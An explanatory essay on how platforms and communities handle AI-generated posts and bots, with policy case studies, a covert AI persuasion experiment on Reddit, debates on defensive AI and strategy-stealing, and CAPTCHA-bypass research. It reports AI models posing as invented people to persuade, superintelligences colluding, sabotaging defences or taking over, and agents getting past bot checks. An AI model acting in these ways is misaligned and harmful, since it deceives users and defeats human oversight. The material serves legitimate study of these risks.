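English Wikipedia has gone furthest in working out how to enforce a rule when the evidence is poor. Its speedy-deletion policy of August 2025 lets administrators delete articles with certain signs of AI authorship without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and fabricated or irrelevant citations, such as beetle research in a computer science article. An administrator who finds such a citation hardly needs to know whether AI produced it, because it would be a serious fault in a human's article too.

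A narrow guideline followed on November 24, 2025, under which language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover additions to existing articles. On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with a broader rule after a discussion. Adair reports that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for refining their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance.

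Autonomous agents were part of the reason for the change. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but only with approval and human supervision. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt more than a human editor could, even one using AI.

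The guideline treats people more cautiously than text. Some editors naturally write like a language model, so style alone isn't enough evidence for sanctions. Others should check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's main content policies and look at the editor's recent work.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors doing large cleanups revert a series of edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. The person who made the edits must also be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the cleanup; otherwise, editors at a noticeboard must agree that removal is appropriate.

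Suppose an editor added 300 paragraphs over two months, and others establish that 40 of them very likely came from a chatbot. Volunteers can remove all 300 without investigating the other 260, provided those fit the same pattern. Anyone who thinks a removed paragraph is worth keeping can restore it, but must first check the text and its sources and take responsibility for it. Some good human writing will be lost, but volunteers will no longer have to spend weeks checking text that someone generated in minutes.

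Enforcement still takes considerable work. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that more than 200 volunteers have registered with English Wikipedia's AI Cleanup project. Since September 24, 2026, the site's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text containing metadata from a major chatbot. The warning catches careless users and reminds people who forget the rules, but someone who retypes the text won't see it.

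Mistaken accusations are the other drawback. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' experience writes that others wrongly accused him of adding AI-generated content to an article he had mostly written himself. He describes seeking a remedy as "bruising" and had not obtained one when he wrote. This is only his side of the dispute, but an innocent editor in his position would have trouble proving it, because few people keep evidence that they wrote their own paragraphs.

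### Hacker News: a rule for people who mean well

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has a much shorter rule in its comment guidelines: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) dates the change to March 11, 2026.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, wrote in 2025 that generated comments had never been allowed, even long before ChatGPT. He was reluctant then to add a formal rule, partly because members were handling the problem well and partly because the boundaries were unclear and kept changing.

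According to dang, the rule covers AI-*edited* comments to protect people who only want help with their English, although it seems harsh on them. He had seen members use ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar and then get angry replies from readers who thought a machine had written it. Members who read the rule will know in advance that imperfect English will be better received.

Members raised reasonable objections in the same thread. One asked whether requesting a synonym counts as AI editing. Another pointed out that moderators notice only the clumsy cases, so they may be judging all AI help by its worst examples. The moderator answered that the site follows the spirit of its rules and deliberately keeps them imprecise. The rules exist mostly to give moderators a basis for explaining what the site is for.

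That suits a site whose regular members recognize one another and whose moderators explain their decisions in public, but it would work much less well for a stranger facing an automated suspension. The moderator also expects the informal policing to get harder, and says members and AI are in a "pattern-matching race".

### curl: a rule that outlived its premise

Curl is a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on. Its maintainers used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws, and by 2025 people were sending them long AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers have to read security reports, because ignoring a real one could put users at risk.

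In May 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that everyone submitting a report would have to answer the question "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test their understanding, and the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop. Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

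The rule failed as the inequality above would predict. According to Stenberg's account in LWN, the question worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to AI use. Those he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The reporters wanted a payment, and few had a reputation with the project to protect.

So curl ended its bounty payments at the end of January 2026. When it resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March, the junk reports had stopped. In daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all involved AI, but 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI.

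Better models probably contributed more to this trend than the end of curl's bounty did. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, and curl's decision can't have caused it there.

By autumn, a ban on AI-assisted vulnerability reports would have made curl less safe. In posts collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg rejects calls to "ignore the slop" because the reports are typically correct and refusing to fix real vulnerabilities would betray curl's users. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

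Human time remained scarce. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. The curl project stopped accepting them from July 1 to August 3, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Since October 26, it has asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that more volunteers can help.

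In one delivery in November, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backward. Nearly all the findings were useful, but people still had to sort and fix them. Curl needed a limit on volume more than a rule about authorship. Hacker News is different because a conversation between humans can't use a machine's contribution, however accurate.

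### Reddit and Digg: checking only the suspects

Reddit, a much larger site with thousands of communities, combines rules with a check on some accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* reports that Reddit announced the policy on March 25, 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label. Accounts that appear automated, for example because they post unusually fast, must confirm that a human is present.

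Using AI to write posts doesn't break Reddit's sitewide policies, but moderators can set stricter rules for their own communities, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. A person may therefore post a chatbot's essay in one community and be banned from another for doing the same.

The checks initially relied on methods built into users' devices, such as Face ID and passkeys, and Reddit was considering others, including World ID. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Most people never have to prove anything, which is an advantage over requiring a credential from everyone who joins. But the policy depends on picking out the right accounts, and an agent that posts at a human pace may never trigger a check. A face scan on someone's own phone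 also doesn't show that they have only one account, so one person could pass the check for each of forty bots.

Digg, a rival that had recently relaunched, shut down earlier the same month. A TechCrunch article reposted in Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026) attributes the closure to bots that Digg couldn't control, and PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* gives a similar explanation. Bots were probably not the only cause, since a new site also has to persuade people to leave Reddit. But they do more harm to a new site, because a thousand fake accounts that would be a nuisance among millions of members can decide what a small community sees. A new site also has few long-standing members who would notice them.

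### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its author a "delta". The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

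The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. They assigned each reply to one of three types. "Generic" replies were based only on the post. "Personalized" replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their Reddit history. "Community-aligned" replies came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

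The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that personalized comments earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Personal data seems to have added little, since personalized comments did only slightly better than generic ones.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to write competing replies, and ordinary members may comment without trying hard to persuade anyone. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy, not only a report of a changed mind. The models had the further advantage of being able to invent relevant experience. They posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

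According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit later said that its own systems had detected many of the accounts. But the community's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university and told members on April 26.

The researchers admitted breaking the community's rule and apologized. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had read every comment before posting to make sure it wasn't harmful. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that nobody had consented to psychological manipulation. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the community's posts, without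 experimenting on its members.

A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

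The rule didn't stop the researchers, who had a strong reason to break it and no standing in the community to lose. It mattered only after they identified themselves, when it gave the moderators clear grounds for complaint. The researchers answered to a university, but a covert influence campaign would have no reason to write to the moderators. Such a rule may even help a covert campaign a little, if members are less wary because they believe everyone there is human.

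Community rules are useful, but they have a serious limit. The Stack Exchange bans reduced detected AI content because many of the people posting it were ordinary members who could be persuaded to stop. A community can expect a rule to reach those people, but it needs another defense against determined outsiders.

### Vouching and invitations

One option is to require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer, which gives the newcomer some standing to lose. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, admits people only by invitation and publishes a tree showing who invited whom. If someone turns out to be a spammer, moderators can take away the inviter's right to invite others. This gives members a reason to be careful about whom they invite, without document checks or eye scans.

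The invitation tree also helps moderators remove an operator's accounts. Suppose an operator gets one invitation, and each of their accounts invites two more. After five rounds there are 63 accounts, all on one branch, and a moderator who spots a few of them can inspect or remove the rest. If the operator instead buys invitations from 63 unrelated members, the accounts don't form a single branch.

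Growth weakens the system gradually. In a group of 50, members mostly invite people they know, and others can ask about a newcomer. A site that wants 50,000 members will need people to invite strangers. If each inviter judges correctly 95% of the time, the chance that every invitation leading to a newcomer was sound is 77% in a chain of five and 60% in a chain of ten. Trouble starts, at no particular size, when moderators no longer know the inviters well enough to tell whether a bad invitation was unlucky or careless, or when invitations become valuable enough to sell.

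Reputation earned on the site is a weaker substitute, because agents can earn it too. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's score for comments that other users like. A personal invitation at least requires a member to take a risk on the newcomer. The relationship credentials that Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues propose could let other sites recognize such endorsements, including careless ones.

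Invitations also keep out people who don't know anyone inside. That may be acceptable for a hobby forum, but a city can't ask residents to find a sponsor before commenting on a bus lane, and a police tip line needs to hear from strangers. Even a well-chosen member can start pasting in chatbot replies a year later. Moderators can then talk to whoever vouched for that member, but only if they notice the replies.

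## The case for defensive AI

Supporters of defensive AI argue that hostile agents can reach people almost anywhere, while segregation protects people only when they are inside the segregated space. A member of an invitation-only forum can still be reached by phone and email, and her job may involve opening attachments from strangers. She may also ask a chatbot which mattress to buy and get an answer based on advertising that someone planted on a site she has never visited.

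Supporters add that defenders can use the same AI as attackers, usually with more money and better access. Besides the public pages that a spammer sees, a site's operator can see when each account signed up, which network address it used and how it voted, and can compare those records across millions of accounts. The operator can also go to court, which someone running bots anonymously cannot do. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), Reddit sued four companies in October 2025, accusing them of getting around protections against scraping.

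Whether a defender has more money than its attackers depends on the defender. Reddit earned $625 million from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, and advertisers pay partly because they believe its users are real, so it has both the money and a reason to fight bots. A volunteer project such as curl has no comparable budget and relies partly on tools that larger companies provide.

### Platform systems that remove abuse

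In July 2026, Reddit described an AI system aimed at a fairly new kind of spam. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that brands were planting stealth marketing on the site to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to draw on Reddit's forums, and chatbots often cite the site, so a few comments praising a mattress can influence people who never use Reddit.

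A personhood credential would do little about this, because a mattress company's marketing manager is a real person and could post with a valid one. Reddit instead looks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account. Once the account posts, Reddit uses language models to look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", according to a company statement quoted in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). For example, thirty accounts that opened in the same week and all recommend the same mattress look suspicious, even if each comment is well written and looks normal on its own.

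Reddit's published figures, as reported by PPC Land, Hutchinson and 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026), measure different things:

| Reddit's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 23 million spam views blocked per day | Volume |
| About 25,000 spam posts and comments stopped per day | Volume |
| Nearly 2 million inauthentic votes revoked per day | Volume |
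| 20% less spam seen by users | Success |
| More than 40% less exposure to harmful content, after faster action against hate and violence | Success |

The volume figures measure how busy the system is. They rise when the filter improves, but also when spammers post more or when the filter removes more genuine posts by mistake. Stopping 25,000 spam items a day is a good result if spammers submit 30,000, but if they submit 250,000, nine out of ten still get through.

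It is unclear even whether inauthentic activity is increasing. Hutchinson treats the 23 million views as a sign of a significant increase, but Reddit attributes the rise in detections mainly to better tools, according to Chinese financial site 中财网's *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖* (2026).

The 20% figure is more useful because it concerns what users saw. However, the reports disagree about the baseline. Hutchinson and 中财网 say it is a year earlier, while 24matins says it is the previous three months. Reddit also can't count spam it never recognizes. If marketers switched to comments that nobody could identify as marketing, measured exposure would fall while real exposure stayed the same.

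Volunteer moderators still handle more than half of the rule-breaking posts on Reddit, 中财网 reports. But the company can see activity that moderators can't. When Reddit let users hide their posting history, moderators noticed bot farms using the feature to escape manual checks. PPC Land notes that Reddit's automated systems work regardless of what a profile shows.

ReachLLM, an agency that helps brands appear in chatbot answers, has had some of its content removed. 中财网 reports that marketers are trying other methods, such as setting up their own specialist communities.

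### Assistants that work for the user

A platform's filter protects users only on that platform, and the platform's owner decides what counts as abuse. An assistant on the user's own device can protect her across phone calls, email and shopping sites, and apply her own standards. Scam Detection on Google's Pixel phones is an existing example. When turned on, it uses an AI model on the phone to check calls for patterns typical of scams, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer, and warns the user during the call.

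A broader assistant could hold back unwanted messages, check a seller's claims against other sources, or point out that a message is written to rush the reader. It wouldn't need to know whether a person or a machine wrote the message, since false urgency is a warning sign either way.

Such an assistant has much less data than a platform does. It might detect inconsistencies in a stranger's story, but not that the stranger told the same story to 500 other people that morning. It also has to process hostile messages, so an attacker can write some to mislead the assistant instead of its user.

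### Finding and repairing flaws

AI agents can carry out some attacks without persuading anyone, such as breaking into a web server through a software flaw. Defenders can use AI to find and repair the flaw first, which closes that route to every attacker, human or machine. Unlike a spam filter, which has to judge each new message, a correct repair keeps working without having to recognize the attacker.

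For example, five vulnerabilities in curl were confirmed after one delivery of results from Anthropic's scanning service. But access to source code is not always an advantage for defenders. Curl's code is public, so an attacker can scan it with a similar tool. The maintainers' advantage is their authority to change the official version. Even so, no one is safer until they write each repair and the companies that use curl install it.

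### AI Labyrinth: wasting a bot's resources

Many websites publish instructions on which pages crawlers should avoid, but some crawlers ignore them. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) introduced a tool that sends these crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. All Cloudflare customers can turn it on, including those on the free plan.

When Cloudflare detects inappropriate bot activity on a customer's site, it adds links to decoy pages. Human visitors shouldn't see these links, according to *Cloudflare is luring web-scraping bots into an ‘AI Labyrinth’*. A crawler that follows one finds a plausible page with links to more generated pages. Cloudflare varies the pages by first generating a range of topics and then writing about each. The text is unrelated to the site, but it contains real scientific facts because the company doesn't want to add misinformation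 to the web.

Suppose a crawler collects 1,500 decoys along with 500 real pages. Its operator pays for four downloads for each useful page, and then has to find the useful ones. Blocking the crawler would protect the site more directly, but The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes Cloudflare as saying that blocking "can alert the attacker that you are on to them". The attacker then returns with a different approach.

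The maze also helps identify bots. Cloudflare assumes that no person would follow four links into irrelevant generated text, so it records the characteristics of any visitor that does and adds that visitor to a list of known bad actors, as The Register's *Cloudflare builds an AI to lead AI scraper bots* (2025) reports.

A crawler's developer could respond by limiting how many links it follows, or by using a language model to discard irrelevant pages. Cloudflare plans to make the links harder to spot, and Hackaday's *Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth Wants Bad Bots To Get Endlessly Lost* (2025) compares the contest to an arms race. The maze is suited to catching crawlers that collect pages in bulk, but an agent that goes straight to a police tip form, fills it in and leaves would probably never enter it.

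### Buterin's case for protecting everyone

The most ambitious arguments for defensive AI concern systems far more capable than today's spam bots. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made one in a July 2025 essay on his own site, replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

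In the scenario's worse ending, companies race ahead without learning how to make AI aligned, so that it reliably pursues what people want. An AI called Consensus-1 eventually takes control of the world and kills everyone. Buterin accepts the buildup for the sake of argument, but doubts that biological weapons, hacking or persuasion would guarantee the AI victory.

Buterin objects that the leading AI gains immense power in the scenario while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the leading AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar panels by 2030, the runner-up could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

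He takes a similar view of persuasion. A person alone would have little chance against a superhuman persuader, but might resist with the help of an AI that analyzed the persuader's claims, even if that AI were slightly less capable than the persuader. He therefore wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own equipment and is "explicitly loyal to them".

Buterin compares defending the sheep by giving them armor with defending them by hunting down all the wolves. He prefers armor because a powerful AI could take over a centralized system of surveillance and enforcement and turn it against the public. He also worries about the assumption that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

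He acknowledges that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that his arguments are stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive than the scenario assumes.

Kokotajlo agrees with him about the danger of relying on one dominant AI, but disagrees that armor is always practical. He points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He also asks who would supply the loyal assistants, since in his scenario nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal by the time people need one.

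Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raises a more immediate problem in the same discussion. He asks where to find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody built one before the delusions appeared. A defense that is technically possible may still arrive late or never. Reddit had a commercial reason to build its filter, but it is less obvious who would pay for an assistant whose only job is to protect its user.

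### If the defending AIs collude

Buterin's argument assumes that some capable AI will be on the defenders' side. A commenter called abramdemski objects that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would depend on them to develop the air filters, secure software and persuasion detectors. The AIs could omit any defense that would stop them, or build it badly. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, he adds, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

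Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argues that even without a common goal, several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate against humanity and divide what they gained.

Tom Davidson answers that sabotage would be risky for the AIs. A company could separately ask its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to.

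Kokotajlo doubts that the evidence would persuade enough people. He compares it to OpenAI's corporate governance, where outsiders can list reforms the company hasn't adopted but disagree about what this implies about its intentions. Finnveden thinks Davidson's test could have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo concedes that this would be a different situation, but he doesn't expect it, because in his scenario the company's leaders already trust the AI.

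Davidson also asks why the AIs would side with each other. One group could reveal the others' plans in exchange for a reward from humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their promises more believable. AIs planning to break the law can't enforce their promises to each other that way. Finnveden replies that people probably wouldn't offer a large enough reward, and that sufficiently advanced AIs could accuse one another in arguments too complicated for humans to judge.

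Davidson's reply makes collusion look less inevitable, but it works only while people can check at least some of what the AIs tell them. That is a reasonable assumption for today's spam filters, though a milder version of abramdemski's point about similar training applies even there. If a spammer and a platform use closely related models, the platform's model may fail to detect the oddities that the spammer's model produces.

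### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, examines a more general version of the claim that defenders can match attackers. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much.

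The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. "Stealing" just means using a plan that is also available to the other side.

Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The argument that humans can keep about 99% of the influence has four main premises:

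1. The long-run outcome depends mainly on how much influence different preferences have. Christiano expects groups with different goals to reach efficient bargains eventually, and thinks that people today can do little to change which outcomes are physically possible.
2. Influence comes largely from money and other resources that serve almost any goal. An aligned AI can copy an unaligned AI's investment plan and put the profits in a different bank account.
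3. Where a plan depends on finding allies with the same values, a majority can copy a minority's plan, although a minority can't always copy the majority's.
4. Humans have AI that is about as capable as the unaligned AI and is aligned with them.

Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each holding 1% of the resources, just as the AI does. If every group uses its share as well as the AI uses its own, nothing distinguishes the 100 parties, and each can expect about 1% of the influence. That leaves humans with 99% overall. Christiano credits this step to Jessica Taylor. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

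Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from when looking for ways it could fail, though he doesn't think it is strictly true.

The initial division of resources matters a great deal. Rohin Shah comments that people who had solved alignment and held 99% of resources would probably keep them, but he finds it less clear how they would get there. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that the first serious attackers could be weaker than the defenders, because an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might act on even a small chance of success, or might misjudge its chances. However, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources.

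The assumption is also hard to apply to online spaces. Suppose a developer uses agents to send 5,000 fake comments to the bus-lane consultation. The lane's supporters could send 5,000 fake comments of their own. Both sides would then have equal influence, but the city would have learned nothing about what residents want. Keeping the consultation useful requires removing the fake comments, so matching the attacker's resources helps only if defenders can use theirs to remove fake comments rather than post more.

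### When defenders can't copy the attacker

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the lack of aligned AI the most important. If every capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Kokotajlo makes a similar objection to Buterin.

AIs with simple, explicit goals might also cooperate more efficiently than 99 groups of humans. People care about things other than long-run influence. If the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the total spending is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, although it started with only 1% of the resources.

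Two of the failures involve persuasion. In the first, an aligned AI takes its goals from what a person wants, so an attacker can redirect the AI by manipulating the person. The kind of loyal assistant Buterin proposes would be vulnerable to this. If a scammer convinced Maria that he was her fiancé, her assistant might help her send him money. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, which is an extreme form of segregation, but that many wouldn't accept the isolation.

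In the second, some ideas are easier to promote than others. A simple ideology may spread faster than a complicated set of values, and people with complicated values can't copy the simple message without changing those values. Accurate information often has the same disadvantage. A health agency that has to explain the uncertainty about a drug can't use the slogan "It cures everything", however good its AI is. Christiano thinks this problem matters more than the first because it can arise before AI becomes very powerful.

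Three other failures matter for defenders who must keep to the law, though Christiano writes more about scruples and attitudes to risk than about legal duties. Someone with no scruples about how they gain resources can get ahead of someone with scruples. A spammer can send messages from hijacked home computers, but Reddit can't hijack computers to fight back. The Zurich researchers' models invented a rape survivor and a trauma counselor to make their arguments more convincing, which an honest campaign can't do even for a good cause.

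Threats are another example. Christiano imagines a 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy the threat, because it wants the world to survive. On a smaller scale, a criminal can threaten to publish a hospital's patient records, but the hospital has no equivalent threat to make.

The last of the three is recklessness. An attacker can release an agent without testing it and accept whatever damage follows, but a hospital has to check that a security update won't shut down its equipment. Christiano expects recklessness to be a minor problem, but he is thinking mainly of technologies that could cause human extinction, and the delay from testing may matter more for everyday defenders.

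People may also limit what their own AI can do. In the comments, Wei Dai argues that an AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano responds that the AI should follow not only its users' narrow instructions but also what they would want on reflection, such as for it to gain resources while leaving them in control. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano relies on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI is safe and on broader ones when arguing that it can compete.

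In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is more pessimistic. He argues that powerful, well-intentioned AI could fail to stop a hostile one because attack is easier than defense, because it lacks resources, or because people don't trust it enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity or social resilience would solve these problems, and considers extreme measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI.

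Filters that screen for suspicious accounts already raise a milder form of the trust problem. A filter that can delete accounts is faster than one that can only flag them for a moderator, but giving it that power means accepting its mistakes.

Christiano identifies one advantage that doesn't depend on copying, which is that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. Reddit can close a spammer's accounts instead of answering with more spam, and a government can prosecute the people behind a fraud. Both first have to work out which accounts are responsible.

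## Can machines be told from people by observation?

A moderator can't remove a chatbot's comment until a person or program recognizes that a chatbot wrote it. Enforcing community rules depends on this recognition, and so does most counter-AI, though repairing software flaws is the main exception. Reddit's filter screens for accounts that post like a coordinated campaign, and Cloudflare's maze serves partly to identify crawlers. Credentials also depend on observation when a site, like Reddit, asks only suspicious accounts to prove that a person is present.

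To tell machines from people, websites mostly observe how visitors and their browsers behave, while schools, journals and forums mostly examine the writing submitted to them.

### Puzzles and background scores

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. Early ones asked visitors to copy distorted letters, and later ones ask them to pick out pictures, click icons in order or drag a piece into place. Some people give up and leave, so many sites now use behavioral scoring instead, which runs in the background and combines signals from the visitor's browser, account history and movements on the page. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each session a score from 0 to 1. Each site decides which scores to accept, and the default threshold is 0.5.

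In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites for four widely used bot-detection products and found at least one on 35,786 sites. About two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number is probably higher, since many sites put such checks only on login or sign-up pages.

The researchers then built seven login pages, each protected by a different version or setting of the four products. They kept the pages online for more than eight months to give the products ordinary traffic to learn from, and tested the pages against seven commercial solver services and eight AI agents.

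A solver service passes a site's check for a customer and returns the token the site expects from a successful visitor. Some services appear to be fully automated, while others are slow enough to suggest human workers or a real browser. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 checks. Each service made 100 attempts at every page it supported, and an attempt counted as a success only if the product's verification system accepted the token.

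| Check | What the visitor sees | Services offering it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A checkbox or nothing, then sometimes an image puzzle | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A checkbox or nothing | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | A simple image puzzle | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | A difficult image puzzle | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

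For most of these checks, the only protection left is the price of getting them solved. Someone who wanted to post 5,000 fake comments on the bus-lane consultation would pay at most $25 to get past a check that the solving services always pass. Solving was already cheap long before AI agents. The hard hCaptcha puzzles were a partial exception, since one of the two services that offered to solve them failed 42 times in 100, although the other never failed.

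reCAPTCHA v3 was much harder for the services because it scores the whole session. A token that a service obtains somewhere else carries little of the history behind a good score. Three services never reached the threshold, and the best one reached it 63% of the time. Still, an attacker who can keep trying needs only about four attempts per success at the average rate. Even at the highest listed price, that comes to roughly two cents.

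Ousat and colleagues asked the agents to log in to the same pages, with 20 attempts each. Manus failed every time. Comet declined to try, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Two cloud-based agents with their own puzzle-solving systems passed reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha checks, though they failed some of the harder hCaptcha puzzles. Only one agent, which worked inside an ordinary user's browser, consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

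In a further experiment, the researchers kept the same agents but changed their browser sessions. Agents that reCAPTCHA v3 had rejected in all 20 attempts got through in at least 18 of 20 when the session belonged to an established user. The check evidently depended more on the session's history than on whether a person or a program was in control.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that any check that spares people from puzzles inevitably has this weakness. Such a check has to trust signals that ordinary users can have, and attackers can acquire those signals too. In their tests, once a trusted session was in place, the check did not make further attempts measurably harder.

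The experiment supports this conclusion better for a few attempts than for a large campaign, because it doesn't show that one established account could make 50,000 attempts on a busy site before anyone noticed. An account with years of ordinary use also takes longer to obtain than the answer to a puzzle. As with PACT's phone numbers and subscriptions, the protection depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

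### What agents still find difficult

Agents that have to solve CAPTCHAs themselves still fail some of them. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best model solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages and 79% on pages with distracting material. On harder versions of five of the ten kinds, the best score was 62%.

Scores fell most when the benchmark also checked how the agent had reached its answer. In a sliding puzzle, the piece had to follow a plausible path as well as end in the right place. The best average under these conditions was 45%. Claude Opus 4.6, which led on the ordinary version, fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle.

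Difficulty varied widely by task. The five leading models could copy distorted text almost perfectly, but none could click a series of icons in the right order more than 56% of the time. They often worked out the answer but then clicked slightly off target or lost track of the sequence.

So the way a person carries out a task may distinguish them from a machine better than the result does. But the models tested date from spring 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Song and colleagues also wrote their own rules for what counts as a plausible solving process, so real products may be stricter or more lenient. An agent that can't solve a puzzle can also pay a service to solve it.

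### How well text detectors work

Browser checks don't help when a person pastes in a chatbot's answer, because a real person is using the browser. A text detector scores the words instead. Some detectors learn from large collections of human and machine writing. Others measure perplexity, which is lower when a language model can more easily predict the words. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does some human writing, such as formulaic technical prose.

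The operator chooses a cutoff and treats any text that scores above it as machine-written. A lower cutoff catches more machine text but also flags more human writing. Researchers often choose the cutoff that flags 1% of texts known to be human-written and then measure how much machine text the detector catches.

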